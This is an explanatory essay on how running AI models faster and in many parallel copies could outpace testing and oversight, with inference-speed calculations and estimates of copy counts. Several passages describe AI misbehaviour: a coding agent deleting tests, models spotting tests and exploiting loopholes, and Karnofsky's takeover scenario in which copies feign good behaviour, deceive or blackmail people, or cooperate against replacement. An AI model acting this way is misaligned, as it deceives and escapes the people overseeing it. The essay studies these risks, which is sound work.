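# AI speed-up, parallel copying and the time left for safeguards

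## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

The owner of an existing artificial intelligence (AI) system can get more work out of it by running it faster than a person thinks (speed-up) and by running many copies at once (parallel copying). Some researchers argue that the two together could bring systems that behave in unintended ways into wide use before anyone has tested them properly or built the means to monitor them.

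The worry is decades old, but it has recently moved from speculation towards policy. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask governments to prepare for an *intelligence explosion*, a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They start from the fact that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

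### Training, running and copying

The argument depends on how companies make these systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a modern AI model as a network of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. In *training*, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, called *weights*, when the output is wrong. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and produces a file containing the weights, which are a very long list of numbers.

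*Running* the model means loading that file onto suitable chips and having them do the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. A language model reads and writes in *tokens*, units of roughly three quarters of a word, and its *serial speed* is the rate at which one running copy processes them. The owner can load the same file on a second machine, or on ten thousand, and each of these *parallel copies* starts with everything the first one learned. A company can therefore add a copy whenever it has spare chips and electricity, while a hospital that wants another surgeon has to wait a decade or more for someone to train.

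Copying a model also copies its faults. If a bank hires a thousand clerks, they will differ in temperament, and some will probably notice if the rest are doing something odd. A thousand copies of one model share the same weights, so a bad habit from training is present in all of them, even though they act differently on different instructions. The developer can replace the faulty weights with better ones on every machine it controls, which is easier than retraining a thousand clerks. But if it publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies that people download.

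*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the model as the engine, an *AI system* as the model plus its surroundings (such as a user interface or a content filter), and an *AI agent* as an AI that plans and acts over many steps with little or no human supervision. A system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This doesn't require malice. For example, a coding agent that deletes a program's tests when asked to make the program pass them is misaligned in a small way.

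*Deployment* is putting a system to real work, for customers or for the company that built it. *Internal deployment* is use inside that company, often before any public release. *Safeguards* are the tests, monitoring, technical limits and rules meant to catch or contain harmful behaviour. *Oversight* means that people, or tools they trust, see what a system does in time to correct or stop it. Timing matters most for what follows, because even a perfect log is not oversight if someone reads it a week after the damage.

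### The argument

1. Soon after a developer finishes a new system, it can run that system much faster than people work, and in large numbers.
2. The developer puts the system to work at once.
3. The system's effects then grow faster than checks that run at human pace.
4. The system may be misaligned in ways that tests have missed.
5. So misaligned systems may be in wide use before safeguards against them exist.

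No step in this argument requires a system cleverer than a person or an intelligence explosion. An explosion would make matters worse, because each round would bring another system that nobody has had time to examine. Since premise 4 is only a claim about what "may" happen, the conclusion describes a danger and does not forecast an event.

Premise 1 assumes that the chips used to train a system can run many fast copies of it once training ends. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a developer could use its training hardware to run millions of copies, each well above human speed. The premise would be false if the new system needed so much computing for each task that its owner could run only a few copies, or only slow ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company would have an AI workforce equal to at least millions of top researchers if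 running costs stay comparable to those of today's systems. If the first expert-level system cost a hundred times as much to run, each million researchers in that estimate would shrink to ten thousand. That is still more than the thousands of researchers such a company employs now, but a much smaller increase.

For premise 2, the important customer is the developer itself. Better software can go back into a company's own research "almost immediately", as Chan and colleagues put it, whereas better hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. Companies use the relevant systems internally first, and outsiders may not see this happening. The premise would fail if developers held new systems back for long testing or released them in small stages, by choice or because a law required it. Slow adoption by other customers would only partly falsify it, because the years a hospital or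 ministry may take to rearrange its work around a new system don't delay the developer's internal use.

The objections to premise 3 seem to me-too-fast thinking about the physical world.

Critics object that the premise overestimates how fast anything can happen outside a computer. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the speed-up is limited whether the remaining tasks are easy or hard. When the tasks in its model are easy, even an agent that picks actions at random soon finds productive ones, so superintelligence speeds the work up only 1.8 times. When they are hard, intelligence helps more, but uncertain hypotheses have to be tested, and experiments and authorisations still take time. This argument is strongest for laboratories and factories, and weaker for software, where the experiment is itself a program.

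Premise 3 would also be false if the checks sped up along with the systems. Chan and colleagues think this could happen in computer security, where attack and defence both run on machines. They are less hopeful about biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects AI-driven research to favour risk over protection more generally, because it may speed up capabilities more than it speeds up safety research, deliberation inside the company and society's ability to understand and respond.

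There is direct evidence for premise 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. The premise would be false if passing the tests came to show that a system was safe, or if training reliably produced the aims developers intended. A weaker possibility is that misaligned behaviour appears early, in small and harmless ways, while only a few copies are running. Whether anyone could use that warning depends on premises 2 and 3.

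### Where the idea comes from

The part about oversight is the oldest. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that a machine need not exceed human intelligence to escape human control, because it may finish its task long before anyone understands its method, and criticism then comes too late to help. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output, and the unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

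The feedback loop comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Premise 4 enters the argument with this proviso. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, includes the proviso when quoting the passage, but Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, leaves it out. Good still thought human survival depended on building the machine early.

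Solomonoff (1985) introduced copying into the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He observed that training the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal but training the next costs very little, because the contents of memory can be copied quickly from one machine to another. He thought that within about ten years of the first human-level machine, ten thousand duplicates could have a total capacity close to that of the whole computer science community, and he calculated that runaway growth might follow. He worried that people would lose the time to adjust, and asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving in a single year. He added that people had not handled nuclear energy very well even with decades to think about it.

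Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the discussion much of its present vocabulary, including three forms that a superintelligence could take:

- *Speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", in the definition that *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes. At ten thousand times human speed, in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, such a mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
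- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, it does best on tasks that people can divide into parts and do in parallel.
- *Quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot.

Bostrom also classified takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, by its length. The next summary in the series, *Superintelligence 6*, gives decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Later usage is looser, and LessWrong's *AI takeoff* extends a "hard" takeoff to months. In this wider sense, a *fast takeoff* is a passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in days to months, rather than years or decades.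 The wider sense is more useful for the timing of safeguards, because an institution that needs a year to write a rule will be too late whether the takeoff lasts days or months.

The researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by economic output instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that he defines a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in a single year. His measure and Bostrom's can give different results if capabilities leap ahead inside a laboratory before deployment, because the economic figures would show little change while the systems changed very fast.

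### Faster is not cleverer

Extra serial speed leads towards Bostrom's speed superintelligence, and extra copies lead towards his collective superintelligence. Neither by itself improves the quality of thought. Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Neither running the dog's mind faster nor making a million copies of it would enable it to read a newspaper.

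Even so, speed could still be dangerous in a mind that starts out at human level. Vinge also imagines a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within some years of the prisoner's own time. Three years at that ratio is about a minute and a half for the masters. But a million is a round number chosen for effect, and the example weakens quickly as the ratio falls. At fifty to one, the same three years would give the masters about three weeks to notice what the prisoner was doing.

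## How much faster than a person can an AI system think?

Vinge could choose any ratio between the prisoner's speed and the masters' for his example. The hardware that runs a language model determines the speed of one copy, and any customer can measure that speed with a stopwatch. Finding a human speed to compare it with is harder.

### One token after another

A language model writes one token at a time, working out each token from all the text so far. It cannot start on the fortieth token until the thirty-ninth exists. A thousand chips can therefore write a thousand essays at the same time, but they cannot each write one word of the same essay. When reading, the model can process tokens in parallel because the whole input is there from the start.

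One way to loosen this rule is *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The checking procedure guarantees that the result has the same statistical properties as text from the large model alone. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) found that large Llama models typically accept 70 to 90% of the tokens drafted by smaller ones. At 80%, the method can roughly double the speed. It cannot do much better, because one token in five is rejected and each rejection discards the rest of the draft.

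*Diffusion* language models start with a text full of blanks and fill in many positions at once, over several rounds, instead of writing one token after another. In *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*, Willison recorded Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion at 857 tokens a second in May 2025. However, Google compared its quality with that of one of its cheapest models, so this was the speed of a low-end model.

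### What one chip can do

Erdil's simplest model covers one chip and short texts. For each token, the chip has to read every weight from its memory and do about two arithmetic operations with it. Having read a weight, the chip can use it for several customers' requests before moving on, and engineers call such a group of requests a *batch*. Each request in the batch is in effect a separate copy of the system at work. The formula is:

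time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the number of bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth (the number of bytes the chip can read per second), b the number of requests in the batch, and C the number of arithmetic operations the chip can do per second. The first term is the time for reading and the second is the time for arithmetic. The chip does both at once, so the total time is the longer of the two.

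The H100, a widely used graphics processing unit (GPU) from NVIDIA, can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second from its memory. If it runs a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, reading all the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds. The model needs one such pass for each token, so it produces about 47 tokens a second. The H100 can also do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on one-byte numbers. When it serves a single request, the arithmetic for each token therefore takes 0.07 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

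Processing more requests at once takes no extra time until b reaches pC/2B, about 300 requests here, when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The chip then produces some 14,000 tokens a second in total, but each request still gets only 47, the same as if the chip were serving it alone.

Erdil assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour. At that price, a full batch costs about 4 cents per million tokens, while a single request on the same chip costs nearly $12 per million tokens and runs at the same speed. This is why running many copies of a model in parallel is much cheaper than speeding up one copy.

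The example overstates what the chip can do, because the 300 requests would fit in memory only if they were all very short. The weights fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, and each request also needs a *cache*, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Erdil estimates that Mistral Large 2, a somewhat larger model, needs a 36-gigabyte cache for one request with 100,000 tokens. With long texts, the chip also loses time reading the caches.

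### More chips, and different chips

The owner can split the weights across several chips, so that each reads only its share. But the chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer of the network, and each exchange takes a few millionths of a second even if the message is tiny. Erdil's formula for this case adds a delay that grows with the square root of the number of chips. Applied to the same 70-billion-weight model, with 80 layers, it gives these figures:

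| H100 chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 0 | 47 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 168 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 308 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 208 |

Running one copy on sixteen chips makes it about six and a half times faster. With sixty-four, it slows down again, because the chips spend most of their time waiting for one another. So even if cost doesn't matter, there is a point beyond which adding chips makes the copy slower.

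Erdil's fuller model gives lower ceilings because it includes the fixed delay in starting each exchange and more realistic memory speeds. A 70-billion-weight model reaches at most 189 tokens a second on 24 H100s, even with speculative decoding. GPT-4 reaches at most 106 tokens a second on 460 H100s, assuming an architecture that Erdil takes from an outside analysis.

As a rule of thumb, the achievable speed also falls with the square root of the number of weights, so a model a hundred times larger runs at about a tenth of the speed. The first system able to do an expert's whole job may well be a very large one, so it would start out slow. But the rule applies only to models that use every weight for every token. DeepSeek-V3, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token, reaches 215 tokens a second in Erdil's model.

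Different hardware can raise the maximum speed. Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but the company Cerebras uses the whole wafer as one. Cerebras (2026) describes a chip with 44 gigabytes of fast memory spread among 900,000 processing cores, with a combined bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100. A leading model is too large for one wafer, so the company places successive groups of layers on successive wafers. The weights stay in place, and only the intermediate results for each token move from one wafer to the next.

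The speed-up from this is less than 6,000-fold. Cerebras presents slow memory as the main problem with GPUs. Erdil thinks the delay between chips matters more for short texts, and calculates that doubling the memory bandwidth alone would cut the time per token by at most 20%. As evidence, Erdil cites Groq, another maker of specialized chips. Groq's chips had up to 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth, about 24 times the H100's, but its service was generally only two or three times as fast as the fastest one on NVIDIA hardware.

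The most extreme design gives up flexibility by building the chip around one model. Willison reports that Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has built a chip for Llama 3.1 8B that runs it at 17,000 tokens a second. That model has only 8 billion weights and was a year and a half old when the chip appeared. In the argument for worry, a company wants to run its newest system at once, so it can't wait for someone to manufacture a chip for it.

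### What companies sell

In February 2026, customers who wanted speed had to pay a lot for it or accept a weaker model. Anthropic offered a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, then its leading model, at 2.5 times the usual speed and six times the usual price ($150 per million output tokens instead of $25). In *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, Goedecke estimates that speed rose from roughly 65 to 170 tokens a second. He guesses that Anthropic used smaller batches, though a reader suggested more aggressive speculative decoding instead.

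Within days OpenAI released Codex-Spark, which ran on Cerebras wafers at more than 1,000 tokens a second, and soon at 1,200. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes it as a smaller version of the company's main coding model. Goedecke found that it got confused and made mistakes with tools in ways the full model never would.

By August, customers no longer had to choose a weaker model to get high speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that the full GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, would run at up to 750 tokens a second, again on Cerebras wafers. That is up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. Cerebras says that the weights and numerical precision are the same as in the standard service. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post on the Cerebras website, Er (2026)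 compares it with published measurements of rival services and reports that it is 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Wafers are no longer the only route to higher speed. In October OpenAI began to offer its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in an Ultrafast mode that runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that this mode is up to eight times as fast as the standard one, but gives no figure in tokens per second. OpenAI used its own internal models to improve the software that runs Astra on these chips, so AI systems are already helping to make AI systems faster. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that OpenAI widened access to Ultrafast again in November.

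Moderate speed has also become cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists output tokens at $50 per million, half that for work that can wait and double for Fast mode, which is a step below Ultrafast. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic sold the same multiple in February at six times the price, although the companies and models differ. The standard price is falling too, with Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, giving $40 per million for the newest Astra.

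OpenAI published no price with the August preview of Ultrafast, so this estimate is rough. At 750 tokens a second, one copy writes 2.7 million tokens in an hour. That would cost $54 at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard rate of $20 per million tokens, or $324 at six times that rate, excluding any charge for input. Many law firms charge more than that for an hour of a partner's time. One copy would be a minor expense for a company with urgent work, but a hundred thousand copies would not.

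### From tokens to human time

One way to compare these speeds with human thought is to suppose that a person thinks at about eight tokens, or six words, a second. This is a guess, since much of thinking isn't in words, but it is faster than most people talk. By this measure, a model generating 750 tokens a second thinks about 90 times as fast as a person.

The other way is to compare finished work. A model often needs many more tokens than a person needs thoughts. It rereads files that a colleague would remember, tries approaches that an expert would know to avoid, and writes out steps that a person would skip. Work that takes a person an hour takes a model roughly 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At 750 tokens a second, the model would be only about 3 to 27 times faster.

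| Service | Tokens per second | Against thought at 8 tokens a second | Against work at 100,000 tokens an hour | Against work at 1 million tokens an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 7 times | 1.9 times | 0.2 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | about 170 | 21 times | 6 times | 0.6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 94 times | 27 times | 2.7 times |

The second conversion is the better guide to how much a company can get done, but its token counts come from an older model. A newer model may need fewer tokens because it makes fewer false starts, or more because it checks its work longer. Newer models have become quicker, at least at using ordinary computer programs. The launch announcement, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, reports simulations in which Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored higher.

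On these figures, the premise that a developer can run a new system much faster than people work is true at Ultrafast speed but doubtful at standard speed, where one copy works at somewhere between 0.2 and 2 times a person's speed. A model can also work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works perhaps 40, so over a week each figure in the last two columns roughly quadruples.

Even the most favourable conversion gives a speed far below those in the classic thought experiments. Bostrom's mind, running at ten thousand times human speed, would have to produce 80,000 tokens a second, nearly five times as many as the Taalas chip produces with a very small model. At 2.7 times human speed, the lowest figure for Ultrafast, Vinge's prisoner would take more than a year of the masters' time to do three years of planning.

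### Waiting for tools, experiments and people

Even these ratios assume that the model is writing all the time. An agent also has to wait, for example for a program to compile or a web page to load, and writing faster doesn't shorten that wait. In its announcement of Codex-Spark, OpenAI estimates how long a coding task takes by adding together the time spent writing output, reading input and running tools, plus the network delay.

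When Cerebras measured the speed-up on whole tasks, it was well below 14 times. GPT-5.6 Sol finished a sample from GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as legal and financial documents, 5.6 times faster in Ultrafast mode than in standard mode. It finished hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where it spends more of its time writing, 6.9 times faster.

If the tokens came 14 times faster, about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks went on things that did not speed up, so even an infinitely fast model would finish the tasks less than nine times faster. But 14 times is the maximum and the average was probably lower, so that share may be smaller. Cerebras also sells the hardware and chose the tests. The tasks involve documents and questions, with few slow experiments.

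The overall speed-up is much smaller when the tools are slow. If an agent spends ten minutes writing code and fifty minutes running the tests, writing 14 times faster shortens the hour to just under 51 minutes. If the test is a chemical reaction that takes a week, the model's speed hardly matters.

Engineers can reduce some of the waiting. While preparing Codex-Spark, OpenAI cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80%, and it planned to extend the change to all its models. The company also says that its researchers used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast they are beginning to get through several rounds in a working day. OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no figures, but its account suggests that some of the waiting in AI research is for other models to finish, and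 that this part shrinks when models run faster.

People are often the slowest part of the process. Goedecke argues that speed isn't worth a loss of accuracy, because users spend most of their time dealing with a model's mistakes and little of it waiting for answers. When an internal system fails at OpenAI, the model reads the logs and helps prepare a fix, but engineers still make the judgement and deploy it. As the model gets faster, the engineers' work takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an engineer needs five minutes to review an hour of the model's work. At standard speed, the review takes up about 8% of the total. At the 6.9-fold speed-up that Cerebras measured, the hour becomes just under nine minutes, and the same review takes up more than a third. A company in a hurry could then save more time by dropping the review than by buying a faster chip.

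## How many copies of one system could run at once?

As soon as a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies at once. Developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each running copy needs only a few dozen, according to *Train once, deploy many* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

### From training to running

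Running a model with N weights takes about 2N operations per token, as in Erdil's formula, and training takes about three times as many. The model first makes a prediction, at the usual cost of 2N, and then the training algorithm works backwards through the network to find out how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about 4N more. Training on D tokens therefore costs about 6ND operations. Dividing this by the cost of running the model for one token gives the number of tokens that the same machines could write in the same time:

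6ND / 2N = 3D

The number of copies depends on how much text the developer used and how long the training took, not on the number of weights, N. A model with ten times as many weights takes ten times as much computation to run, but its developer also needed ten times as many chips to train it on the same text in the same time.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5 million a second. If a person thinks at eight tokens a second, that is enough to run about 600,000 copies at human thinking speed. The number is smaller when measured by finished work. If each hour of a person's work takes 100,000 to 1 million tokens, the chips could do the work of about 18,000 to 180,000 people at once.

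### What changes the figure

The calculation assumes that chips are equally efficient at training and running models, but they are usually less efficient at running them. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes that a leading company gets 40% of the theoretical maximum out of its chips. Epoch AI puts the share for running models at only 5 to 30%. If the 40% applies to training, the estimate of 600,000 copies falls to between 75,000 and 450,000.

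Long inputs can reduce the number of copies much further. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast the world's 3.4 million newest NVIDIA chips at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6, a large model with published weights. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. That falls to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000. The full fortyfold drop would reduce 600,000 copies to 15,000.

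That estimate is probably too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI assumes that all the input in each request still has to be processed. An agent on a long task mostly adds to text that the chips have already processed, and the operator can keep the results in a cache from one step to the next. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes this reuse as extremely high in agents' work. But the caches take up memory, which limits how many agents can share a chip.

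Reinforcement learning also complicates the formula. The model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed, so the model writes much of its own training text and the total training compute rises above 6ND. The developer can run more copies afterwards if it buys extra chips for this training, but not if it uses the same chips for longer. However, reinforcement learning teaches models to reason at length before they answer, so each piece of work takes more tokens.

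Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that if a new system's ability comes from more computing per task rather than a larger training run, its owner can use it for correspondingly fewer tasks on the first day. The first human-level systems might cost more than people doing the same work. In that case, researchers would have some time to study the systems before they had much effect on the world.

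### Why the published estimates differ a thousandfold

The training run in the example is small for a leading company. If the model used 150 billion weights for each token, about 4,000 H100s could finish the run in 100 days. A leading company has far more chips than that in total, and most published estimates of how many copies could run at once start from the total.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running models and could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. It converted this output into an equivalent number of human workers in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which gives 80 million workers. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 7 million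 workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

Chan and colleagues used a similar method in September 2026, but with AI research tasks. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000, the average number of tokens that models wrote in attempts lasting up to eight hours. That gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a factor of ten either way. One weakness is that a model may write half a million tokens without solving a problem that an expert would have solved in a day, in which case those tokens haven't replaced a day of the expert's work.

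An older method compares computers with brains. Epoch AI also tried this, assuming a brain is equivalent to 10^15 operations a second, and calculated that OpenAI's chips could support only about 100,000 workers, about seventy times fewer than its main estimate. The article says 500 times fewer, which doesn't match its own figures.

The highest estimate also comes from comparing computers with brains. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) relies on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing a human-level system would need. It assumes 10^30 operations to train the system and 10^14 operations a second to run it. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year.

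Karnofsky's figure is nearly three thousand times the other brain-based estimate because he assumes that each copy needs a tenth as much computation and that far more computation is available. His total of 10^30 operations in a year is about 270 times what Epoch AI thought OpenAI could devote to running models.

The gap between the brain-based and token-based estimates has a different cause. At eight tokens a second, GPT-5 needs roughly 1 trillion to 5 trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than Epoch AI's figure for a brain. People who count tokens assume that a system able to do an expert's whole job will need about as much computation as today's models, while those who use the brain figure assume it will need hundreds of times more. It is hard to tell which assumption is right before such a system exists.

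The remaining disagreement is mostly about how fast one worker should run. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that all the chips in the world could run only 6.8 million workers, because each worker writes 100 tokens a second. Dean forecasts 300,000 copies in early 2027, each at 230 tokens a second. The last column below converts the token-based estimates to a common speed of eight tokens a second.

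| Estimate | Chips | Tokens per second in total | Published number | Copies at 8 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 220 million | 7 million | 27 million |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2026 | 116 million | 2 million to 200 million | 14 million |
| Dean | 6% of one company's chips, early 2027 (forecast) | 69 million | 300,000 | 9 million |
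| 01.me | All chips for running models worldwide, early 2026 | 675 million | 6.8 million | 84 million |

At the same speed, the three figures for a single company differ by at most a factor of about three, although Dean's covers only a small part of the future stock.

The conversion is somewhat artificial, because the owner has to give up some total output to make each copy faster. Dean gives the example of 1,000 powerful chips of a kind expected in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion weights. Each chip has room for the weights and the caches of about 440 requests, so the owner could run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the owner instead spread the model over groups of ten chips and gave each group only ten requests, there would be 1,000 copies running at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be thirty times faster, but total output would fall by more than 90%.

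### Newer figures for chips

Companies have added chips quickly since Epoch AI made its estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic):

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 million to 2.19 million |
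| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 million to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 million to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 million to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 million to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure comes from the electrical power the company says it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks it against OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending, which gives 1.64 million, so the figure is probably about right. It is roughly a tenth of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

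OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to run models for customers. Half of its 1.74 million chips is 870,000, nearly twice the number used in the estimate of 7 million workers. With everything else unchanged, the estimate would rise to about 13 million. It would rise to 25 million if OpenAI stopped all research and training and used every chip to run copies.

These figures are a year old. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's computing spending is tripling each year and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The newest models also seem to need more computing per token. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40. If prices roughly follow costs, the extra chips may not have let OpenAI run many more copies of its best model than it could a year ago.

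### What counts as a worker

All these estimates describe how much work the chips could do if the model were capable of it. A pocket calculator can do more arithmetic in a day than a thousand clerks, but it isn't equivalent to a thousand employees because it can't do the rest of their work. Epoch AI likewise limits its figure of 7 million to tasks that AI systems can already perform.

The number of human workers that the chips can match also depends on the task. GPT-5 translates a document with far fewer tokens than a person would use, if thoughts were counted in tokens, so the same chips do the work of more translators than programmers. If the model can't do a task at all, the chips match no workers, however many copies the company runs.

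Current systems still fail at many whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, to a standard that a paying client would accept. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8% of them, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

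A company running millions of copies of one system would have a huge surplus of some skills and completely lack others. But a single improvement to the model can give every copy a missing skill at once, so the number of copies that can do a particular job might go from almost none to millions when the company replaces one model with the next.

### Could numbers alone overpower humanity?

Karnofsky's estimate is part of his argument that AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He imagines several hundred million systems working together against humanity, each able to do whatever a skilled person could do remotely from a computer. They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than a thousand to one and equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money, rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until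 there were billions of them. Karnofsky compares them to a hostile population of highly skilled people on another planet who can act on Earth only through the internet.

People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects the systems to prepare for that by behaving well while their numbers grow. Meanwhile, they could persuade, deceive or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or disguise what a company's machines were doing as useful work. He thinks there would probably be some warning signs, but notes that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

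Karnofsky's number is the easiest part to challenge, because it depends on an old forecast of how much computing it would take to train the first human-level system. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 2,000 times fewer than he assumed. If a run of that size produced a human-level system, and each copy needed as much computing to run as he assumed, the computing used for training would support only about 160,000 copies for a year, about as many as one large company employs. Even Epoch AI's figure of 7 million copies would be less than 0.2% of the world's working-age population.

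Growth could make this objection out of date within a few years. The computing used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI, 2026). At that rate, it would rise from the amount used for Grok 4 to 10^30 operations in less than five years. The world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, and if one company's capacity kept pace, 7 million workers would become 300 million in about two and a half years. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow this growth. Smaller numbers could also matter a great deal in a single field. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so 7 million capable AI researchers would outnumber them 700 to one.

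The assumption that the copies would work together is harder to assess. Karnofsky assumes it and leaves the reasons for other essays. Copies of one model share their flaws, but those flaws don't have to give them a common aim. Suppose every copy wants its own task to be marked as a success and will cheat to get there. A million such copies would do a lot of damage, but none would have a reason to help the others. If every copy wanted to stop the company from replacing the model, they would all want the same outcome and could gain by cooperating.

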